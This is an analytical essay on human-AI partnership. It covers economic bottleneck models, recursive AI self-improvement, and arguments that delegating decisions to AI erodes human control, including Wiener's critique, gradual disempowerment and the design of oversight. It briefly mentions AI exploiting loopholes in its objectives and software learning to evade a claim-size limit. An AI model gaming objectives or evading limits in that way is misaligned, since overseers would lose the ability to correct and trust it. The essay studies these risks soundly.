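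Rainey also considers transmissible cancers because AI comes from within human society, whereas mitochondria came from outside the lineage that took them in. A tumour that spreads among dogs, another among Tasmanian devils and several in shellfish all began as an animal's own cells. The cells escaped the body's controls, moved to other animals and have continued to evolve as separate, parasitic lineages. They show that something a lineage produces can become independent and harm it.

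Cells that escape control can end up helping the group they belong to. In experiments with microbes, mutant lineages that exploited simple groups came, under suitable conditions, to help those groups reproduce, much as the germ line does in a body. Whether a lineage helps its host depends on how it spreads. The mutant microbes left more descendants when their group did, whereas a transmissible tumour spreads by infecting new animals and gains nothing when its host has young. Similarly, an AI system's effect on its users depends on why people and companies copy it. If they copy it because its users are better off, its spread and their welfare go together, but it can spread widely while harming users if it is copied because they find it hard to stop or because it serves an owner at their expense.

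## The theory of bottlenecks in progress

Even if people and machines together could think far better than people do now, they might still change the world slowly. A drug company's software might propose a promising molecule every morning, but the company must still make the molecule, test it on animals and then on patients, wait for the results, and get a regulator's approval. If the laboratory can test only one molecule a month, about thirty proposals arrive for every one it tests. The delay has moved from design to testing, and in other fields the slow step is review, agreement or construction.

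This objection challenges the conversion assumption, that faster or better thinking leads to faster progress. It is a stronger objection to faster thinking than to better thinking. Doubling the number of proposals would not help the company, because its laboratory is already running as many tests as it can. If each proposal were twice as likely to work, the company would get twice as many useful drugs from the same number of tests.

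### Amdahl's law

A job that passes through several steps in turn gains something from one faster step, even if the others stay slow. Computer engineers calculate the gain with a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with programs that run on many processors at once. Suppose the whole job used to take one unit of time, and a machine speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

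S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In Licklider's record of his own working hours, preparation took 85 per cent of the time, so p is 0.85. A machine that did the preparation ten times faster would have cut his total time to 0.15 + 0.085 = 0.235 of the original, making him about 4.3 times faster. A machine a hundred times faster would have made him 6.3 times faster, and an infinitely fast one only 6.7 times.

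The tenfold machine also changes where further help is most useful. Thinking, which used to fill 15 per cent of Licklider's time, now fills nearly two-thirds of a much shorter working day. Helping him think twice as fast would raise the overall speed-up from 4.3 to about 6.3, almost as much as an infinitely fast machine would.

Most of the gain in speed from automating a job comes when the last few steps are automated. A machine that did half of a job instantly would only double the speed, but one that did 95 per cent would make the job 20 times faster, and one that did 99 per cent a hundred times faster. A sceptic can point out that the last few steps limit the speed of the whole job. An optimist can reply that the formula predicts disappointing results halfway through, so such results are weak evidence about the final gain.

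Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose steps follow one another, so it does not measure what Licklider might have gained by choosing different problems.

### Economies as chains of weak links

Economists have a similar theory for whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the worst-performed tasks limit the total. They call these tasks weak links. With two tasks, the production function is

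Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complementary, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one of them.

Take a firm that designs houses and builds them, with equal weights on the two tasks and an elasticity of one half. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then −1, and the formula becomes

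Y = 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. Raising design to ten units gives 1.8, and unlimited design gives 2, so perfect design software could at most double the firm's output. Amdahl's law gives the same results when p is one half. At this elasticity the two formulas have the same form, except that the economists use a task's share of costs instead of its share of time.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the general case. If machines perform tasks that make up a share c of the economy's costs, and become infinitely productive at them while everything else stays the same, output multiplies by

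(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to different shares and elasticities.

| Share of costs with unlimited automation | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so on this reckoning an infinite supply of it would make the country only 1 or 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for roughly a third of output. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited automation of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75, it would more than triple output. The case for strong bottlenecks therefore depends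 heavily on an elasticity that is hard to observe. The nearest estimate they cite is 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures substitution between capital and labour, which may differ from substitution between tasks.

The growth of computing power has already given the theory a rough test. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence against perfect substitution between tasks, but it doesn't show how complementary they are, because many different elasticities would produce a gain far below 100-million-fold.

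The theory also explains why a sector can improve enormously yet come to matter less to overall growth. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often come to account for a smaller share of the economy while slower ones account for more, an effect economists call the cost disease. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Nearly all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

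Life can change quickly even when the economy as a whole grows slowly. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease is compatible with radical change across broad sectors and large gains in living standards. A family whose medicines, schooling and legal advice became almost free would be much better off, even if rents and restaurant meals then made up most of the economy. A civilisation could well count as more advanced because of such gains, even if its growth rate stayed at 2 per cent.

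Weak links also make some kinds of harm easier. In the working-paper version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that when everything depends on every link, damage to just one can be very harmful. A machine that is superhuman only at software might do little for growth, but somebody could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Society could then face serious risks from AI well before it saw most of the benefits.

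### The production of ideas

In these models, long-run growth comes from new ideas, and research has weak links of its own. Economists often write the production function for ideas as

dA/dt = q × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people find the easy ones first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

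g = q × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, the denominator rises with every discovery, so a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, effort has to keep rising. The two rates are then related by

g = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is quantitative evidence for the doubt about Bostrom's planet full of Newtons. It also means that some of any extra thinking machines supply will go into maintaining the current rate of growth.

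Jones and Tonetti draw on that work to set λ at 1 and φ at −2. With those values, research effort must grow by 3 per cent a year for ideas to grow by 1 per cent.

Under the formula, a single improvement in research permanently enlarges the stock of ideas but raises growth only temporarily. Suppose effort and ideas are growing at those rates, and AI then makes every researcher ten times as productive, with no further improvement. The growth of ideas jumps from 1 per cent a year to 10 per cent. As the stock of ideas increases, new ones become harder to find, and growth falls to about 3 per cent after ten years and 1.25 per cent after fifty, eventually returning to 1 per cent. The stock of ideas ends up a little more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

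Suppose instead that steadily improving machines raise the growth of research effort from 3 per cent a year to 6. The growth rate of ideas rises gradually towards 2 per cent and stays there. This society takes about a century to overtake the one that had the single tenfold jump. Someone who mainly wants cures within their own lifetime might reasonably prefer the jump, although only the steady improvement raises the long-run growth rate.

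Aghion and colleagues draw the same distinction for research made up of complementary tasks. If machines take over some research tasks and then stop, the stock of ideas rises, but in the usual case, where φ is below 1, long-run growth does not. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, long-run growth rises even with a fixed number of researchers, because those researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Once machines can do every research task, the equations can produce infinite income in a finite time. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

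### Ways round a slow step

Supporters of the proposal can reply that machines may speed up the slow step too, and history gives them some support. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. About 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, most of the growth came from automating one slow step after another. The estimate is less reliable than it looks, because they used an AI research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they themselves call a "heroic measurement".

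In their simulations, growth depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

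*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups mainly to how seriously they take bottlenecks. They also disagree about when automation will arrive. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, a higher figure than in his March 2026 draft with Tonetti. It predicts at least 30 per cent, on the grounds that automation will come sooner. A forecast of earlier automation is compatible with the theory of weak links, since the model predicts very rapid growth once few links remain.

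This reply is a problem for defenders of symbiosis, because automating the slow step may rescue fast progress by removing the human partner. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when machines can do the last task that needed a person. If people permanently keep even a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. A lasting partnership would therefore require either that people keep getting better at their share of the work, perhaps with a machine's help, or that society accept slower growth.

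Reorganising the work is often more compatible with keeping people in it. The drug company could use its software to rule out weak molecules in simulation, so that the laboratory tests ten candidates instead of a hundred. In Amdahl's formula, this shrinks the slow share, which no increase in s can do. Freed workers can also move to the slow task. Suppose the housing firm had one worker designing and another building. If software supplies unlimited designs and the designer learns to build, twice as much building gets done, and total output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for remote work leaves out such moves because it holds everything else constant. It therefore probably understates the gain over a decade or two, though few workers could switch tasks in the short run.

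Some waits are hard to shorten by reorganising the work. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, unless doctors find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. Better thinking could help researchers find such a sign, but proving that it works would take at least one long trial.

When the slow step is reading, arguing or agreeing, machines might help with it directly. A planning office facing four thousand objections to a railway could use software to group them, find the few complaints behind them and show where the opponents agree, as Weyl hopes the Polis tool can. Supporters should prefer this to full automation, because it speeds up the decision and still leaves it to people.

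Machine summaries of people's positions work best where people disagree because they lack information. If two towns each want a station and there is money for only one, a clearer summary may just show them that the conflict is real. Delay can also serve a purpose, such as giving people time to object, so removing it may reduce their control.

### Feedback loops in AI research

AI research is a good place to look for machines that remove their own bottlenecks, because a better AI system can help researchers build the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would become self-sustaining, which they define as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

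The main loop has three parts. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable systems, and more capable systems add to research effort. For each part, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration sustains itself if the three multiply to more than 1:

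(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort with no new staff or computers, which is roughly 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

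They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent a point. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. Growth of 9 per cent a point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points, whereas 15 per cent would have given more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

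Both sides of that comparison are uncertain. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and it comes from a report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Making one engineer four times as productive also increases total research effort less than fourfold, because much of the work depends on computing power. These problems suggest that the loop is weaker than 9 per cent implies. However, the figure for the last few of the 16 points could be much higher than the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

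Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. As the improved process comes to need almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all the compute used, as in the house-building example. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A process can also reach a limit on its efficiency. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

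AI systems might also improve quickly at the narrow skills that AI research needs, such as optimising code, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Software and mathematics could then advance quickly while most of the economy changed little. However, more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, easing some of the shortages that would otherwise slow research.

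### The missing measurements

These models can show which beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, someone who thinks that tasks are strongly complementary and that people will always perform some of them cannot also expect explosive growth. The models can also show which estimates would settle a dispute, but several of those estimates do not exist yet.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with AI capability, the quantity on which their threshold depends. They found no data on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research. Nor does anyone know how far extra thinking can replace experiments. They cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments are essential, even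 a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for computer time. The one attempt they report to measure whether labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

METR has tried to estimate how much work progress takes in one small case, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants made 82 improvements that sped up training 33-fold. METR estimated that each 1 per cent increase in speed had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. This figure is very uncertain, as it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's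 own estimates. METR also had AI agents work on an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. Repeating a test like this with newer systems could show whether AI is becoming cheaper than people at finding further improvements, at least on tasks where results can be timed.

Nobody knows what share of tasks in a whole economy will always need people. Jones and Tonetti try different values, and in their slower simulation the resulting paths look the same for about 75 years. Economists might therefore be unable to tell from the next few decades of growth figures which path society was on.

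None of these equations has a separate variable for political agreement. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In their model, these cancellations would appear only as a slower supply of computing power, although the people living nearby were deciding what to allow near their homes.

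## The argument that integration gives up human control

In many organisations the slowest step is a person checking or approving something. A firm can remove the delay by delegating the decision to a machine, with or without later human review. Critics of human-machine symbiosis fear that such delegations, each sensible on its own, will add up until people can no longer set the goals or correct the system. The control assumption would then fail even though nobody had decided to give up control.

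While Norbert Wiener worried about a single machine too fast for its operators to correct, more recent critics worry that people could lose control of whole economies and states, even if every machine in them did exactly what its owner asked.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He thought this belief made the public complacent. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that chose moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces gained and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and worked out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

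Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, just as a driver may see the danger too late to brake before hitting a wall. Being able to stop a machine is also useless to someone who doesn't know when to stop it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so he cannot stand. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory gives its machinery the wrong purpose by programming it for maximum output. The machinery works perfectly, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped production, six months of unsaleable bottles have piled up and he goes bankrupt.

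Wiener noticed that a mismatch in speed causes trouble whichever partner is faster. Science, for example, develops over generations, so a single scientist sees only a small part of it and can hardly judge where it is going. Wiener therefore rejected the "naive assumption" that using new powers faster is always better. Anyone who proposes to speed up civilisation has to defend that assumption.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, later called the new field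 "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still held this view in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's (Samuel, 1981), where he described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

Samuel's description is still literally true of systems that learn, since people choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, but this doesn't mean they can predict the result. Samuel specified how his program should adjust its weights, but he did not choose the weights it used to beat him. According to *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025), engineers have since moved from handwritten rules to neural networks that acquire implicit objectives during large-scale training. Some systems exploit loopholes in a stated objective instead of doing the task. Carrying out human intentions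 faithfully may not be enough either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that the intentions may be faulty, and that a machine will meet situations for which its operator has no intention.

Samuel was right that a machine can do damage without a will of its own, and that people remain responsible for what they build. Wiener agreed with him about this more than their exchange suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". They disagreed about whether people could correct a mistake in time. Wiener's warning applies to machines whose actions are too fast and too hard to reverse for anyone to step in. Many machines are not like that, such as a program that drafts contracts and can wait for a person to sign them.

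Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But a machine, unlike a slave, may not start with interests of its own.

### The argument from competition

Keeping a person in every important decision would be a precaution, but organisations that do this are slower and may lose to those that delegate to machines. The essayist Gwern Branwen applies this argument to the choice between tool AI, which only advises, and agent AI, which acts. Even people who would feel safer with a tool may buy the agent, because it can act without waiting for them.

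In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind in investment, purchasing and managing supplies, partly because oversight slows their decisions. A skilled worker also takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy software for the price of the computing. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that have few equivalents for machines. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so employers run short of staff and need the machines sooner. States face similar pressure from rival states.

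Automated firms might also prefer to deal with one another. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario from Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) in which companies automate their work and then favour fully automated trading partners because deals with them go through faster. The companies eventually form a closed "production web" that neither employs people nor sells to them, so the companies have no commercial reason to protect people.

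How strongly competition pushes firms to drop human checks depends largely on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a lender spends £2 on a human check of each loan application, and the checks catch one wrongful refusal in every hundred applications. The lender will drop the checks unless a wrongful refusal costs it more than £200. If it loses only £50 in profit while the applicant loses £1,000, the lender saves money by dropping the checks, even though they prevent losses far greater than their cost. If the law made lenders compensate applicants in full, those that kept the checks would have lower costs than those that dropped them.

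Competition therefore rewards whichever option customers and the law make cheapest, and that can include human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the law will keep limiting delegation, because companies that profit from delegation can spend some of the profit on changing the rules. National law also does little to limit competition from abroad.

### Gradual disempowerment

For Kulveit and colleagues, gradual disempowerment affects cultures as well as economies and states. They set out their case in six claims:

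1. Large social systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
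4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. For example, a company can turn economic power into political influence and use it to gain more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

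The central idea is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human work. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and sell coffee because shoppers have money to buy it, and shoppers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

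Kulveit and colleagues' main political example is a state funded mostly by taxes on AI profits. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a financial reason to keep them educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. If machines produced most of the revenue, a general strike would barely reduce it, and the government would have less reason to listen to the strikers, even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can neglect most citizens as long as they keep the army and the elite loyal. Automation could make even the army's loyalty less necessary, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas machines might obey the order.

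Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would prevent poverty, but it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Owning shares in the machines may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive when a government gets money from sources other than its people's work. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence although few employers need their work. However, Norway still needs its workers, and workers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to retire too. No society has yet stopped needing most people's work,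 so neither example fully tests whether people would keep their political influence if that happened.

Culture may depend on people in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers could no longer spread, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' systems behave similarly. This suggests that machines can help keep a cultural pattern alive, though Sydney itself did little harm.

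People might not notice that they were losing influence. In the milder version of the scenario, they grow richer and economic growth is strong while machines make more and more of the decisions. People might also stop being essential to the whole, unlike the parts in evolutionary mergers, which lose autonomy but are still needed.

Delegation does not always lead to this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define people as permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way to regain power. This is a useful standard for judging human-machine symbiosis because it allows a society to delegate a great deal as long as it can still reverse the decision. Kulveit and colleagues treat the general problem as unsolved,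 and their research questions include how to tell beneficial augmentation from displacement that makes people lose their influence.

### The trade-off between speed and control

The cost of control is easiest to see in a single office. Suppose an insurer's software settles 2,000 claims a day and gets one in a hundred wrong, which makes 20 errors. A reviewer has time to check 20 claims, and for simplicity she recognises every error she sees. If she picks claims at random, she can expect to catch

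20 × (20/2,000) = 0.2 errors a day.

On about four days out of five, the reviewer finds nothing wrong, while about 20 errors go through. Checking every claim would take a hundred reviewers and cancel much of the software's benefit.

Random checks are better at measuring the error rate than at catching errors. If a faulty update made 30 per cent of decisions wrong, 20 random checks would almost certainly reveal it the same day. A rise from 1 per cent to 2 would be much harder to spot. After ten working weeks she would expect to have found about 20 errors instead of 10, a fairly clear difference, but by then the software would have made about a thousand extra errors. Wiener's point about slow correction therefore applies to small, lasting faults even in a slow-paced office.

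She can catch more errors by focusing on the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer can identify 100 claims a day that contain half of all the errors, perhaps because they are unusual or their documents conflict. If she checks 20 of those, she can expect to catch 2 errors, ten times as many as before. The gain depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. If the score comes from the same software that settles the claims, it may rate a claim as safe when the software has settled it wrongly but with high confidence, so she should also check a few claims at random.

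Counting errors also ignores how much each one costs. Suppose ten of the daily claims are very large, and an error on one of them costs £100,000, compared with £500 for an ordinary claim. If the error rate is the same for both, the large claims produce only one error every ten days but account for about half of the expected loss of nearly £20,000 a day. The insurer can set a limit in advance above which the software needs a person's approval to settle a claim. The reviewer then spends half her time on the ten large claims and half on the risky ordinary ones.

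| What the insurer checks | Errors caught a day, out of 20 | Share of expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim, with 100 reviewers | 20 | All |
| 20 claims at random | 0.2 | 1 per cent |
| 20 of the 100 riskiest ordinary claims | 2 | 5 per cent |
| All 10 large claims and 10 of the riskiest ordinary claims | 1.1 | 53 per cent |

The last arrangement catches fewer errors than checking purely by risk, but it prevents about ten times as much loss. It also lets 1,980 of the 2,000 claims go through at full speed.

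A limit can work even when nobody understands the machine or notices a mistake. An instruction to stop when the warehouse was full would have saved Wiener's bottle maker. For a system that makes 2,000 decisions a second, limits set in advance may be the only control that acts quickly enough. People still need to review and update these limits, because software rewarded for fast settlements might learn to get around a limit on claim size by splitting a large claim into several small ones.

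A veto is the power to stop a decision before it takes effect. The insurer could allow time for one by holding each refusal for a week and telling the claimant the reason. If ten of the 20 daily errors are wrongful refusals and four of those claimants object, the insurer learns of four errors, more than the reviewer finds by any method she has time for. But someone must then handle all the objections, including unjustified ones, and few claimants will report an overpayment.

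The insurer also needs to be able to switch the software off entirely if the random checks show a sudden rise in errors. That ability is of little use if everyone who could settle claims by hand has left. Keeping some of them employed and in practice costs money every year. A competitor that doesn't do this saves that money, and is worse off only when it has to switch its own software off.

Speed and control therefore conflict less than they would if people had to check either everything or nothing. They conflict most where the largest decisions are also the most urgent, as in war. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI autonomy and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to get round it. This suggests choosing limits like the insurer's,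 which sacrifice little value and prevent a lot of harm.

### Resistance, slow adoption and institutions

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises the serious objection that gradual scenarios contain a lot of feedback that makes matters worse and none that counteracts it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently writers have bargained and struck for rules on the use of AI.

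A single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely to Jedlička, because he also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of market regulation and social insurance may soften the shock of job losses, while the Communist Party's hold on China's economy lets it control more tightly how companies use AI. Early choices can also be hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and governments may now be making decisions about AI that last as long as that one.

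His term "social singularity" describes a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a breakthrough in AI, whether or not it ever arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, fear of losing control of AI could lead people to restrict it before they have lost control.

Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the scenario he criticises, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why that might fail. His historical cases are mixed. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and writers could strike effectively because studios needed scripts. People whose work nobody needs would have no such leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people are still necessary, and the social singularity is a reason to think that it might come early enough.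 Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power, and that people could still lose control permanently. His critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it does not show that the outcome will be good.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried, because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough for societies to govern it. The theory of bottlenecks partly supports this view, because any essential task that machines can't do also keeps people necessary. If workers still earned most of the income, as they do in Aghion and colleagues' simulation, they would keep some influence as customers and taxpayers.

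The two main objections to symbiosis, that bottlenecks will slow progress and that people will lose control, partly weaken each other. If bottlenecks are strong, civilisation advances more slowly but people keep much of their influence. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only once no task needs a person, which is also when the worry about control is greatest.

Slow adoption gives people time but does not by itself change what competition rewards. Delegation could also be rapid in a few important places, such as armed forces or financial markets, even if adoption is slow on average.

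Another reply is that institutions have always constrained agents more capable than their overseers. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, and few ministers could command an army, yet societies manage surgeons and generals through licences, audits, lawsuits, second opinions and the threat of dismissal. None of these requires the overseer to be as able as the expert. If this is right, it also answers Wiener's story of the Greek slave, because the master in that story had no independent auditor.

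Many of the methods institutions use to control experts rely on facts about people. An expert can do only so much harm in a day, fears prison, and works beside colleagues who may report what they see. A thousand copies of one program can make the same mistake at once, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. But an overseer can test software on thousands of staged cases, record everything it does, and restore an earlier version, none of which is possible with a human expert. Whether institutions can control capable machines will depend on how well methods like these replace the ones that no longer work.

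### Observations that would count for or against each side

Rising incomes would not count against gradual disempowerment, because people could become richer while losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more specific measures, such as labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation. The case for disempowerment would be stronger if these measures showed a growing role for machines while voters, workers and consumers found it harder to change what companies and governments did. The central idea would be in serious doubt if labour's share fell a long way and governments remained just as responsive to ordinary citizens.

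Researchers could test the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues on local governments, before whole countries change. Some local governments may come to draw most of their revenue from data centres. If their schools and services get worse, or their officials stop responding to residents, compared with similar places that still rely on residents' taxes, that would support the argument. The test would be imperfect, because residents can move away and national law protects them.

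If the argument from competition is right, firms with human checks will lose customers to otherwise similar firms without them, and firms will not bring the checks back after mistakes. The argument would be weaker if careful firms kept their customers wherever the law makes companies pay for their errors. The important evidence for Jedlička's view is whether protests and laws permanently change how organisations use AI or only delay them. A restriction that survived for years after rival countries had dropped theirs would be strong evidence that competition does not determine everything.

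Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether operators can foresee and correct what a system does. Harmful behaviour that careful testing had missed and that operators stopped too late would support Wiener. Samuel's confidence would look better justified if operators regularly predicted how a learning system would behave in new situations, and corrected unexpected behaviour before it did damage.

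An organisation can test its control of a system directly by switching the system off for a day, without warning staff, and seeing whether they can still do the work. General comparisons of how fast AI and oversight are growing are harder to interpret. Sienicki and Sienicki note that there is no agreed scale for measuring both, and that safeguards may remain adequate while the gap widens, or already be inadequate while it stays the same.

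## Experiments and competitions that pair people with AI

The bookkeeper and the insurer's reviewer were imaginary, so the mistakes people catch in practice still have to be measured. Since 2020, researchers have run several hundred experiments in which people work with an AI system on a set task. These are the most direct tests of the complementarity assumption, but most are short. Chess, Go and forecasting have longer records, which help to show how the human contribution changes as machines improve.

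### What a trial has to compare

Suppose a hospital tests a program that reads X-rays. On the same 100 images, a doctor alone gets 70 right, the program alone gets 85, and the doctor using the program gets 80. The program improves the doctor's score by 10 points, which is augmentation. But the pair scores 5 points less than the program alone, so there is no synergy. If the trial had not tested the program alone, the hospital would have seen only the 10-point gain. It might then have put the doctor in charge of the program without knowing that the program alone would get five more images right in every 100.

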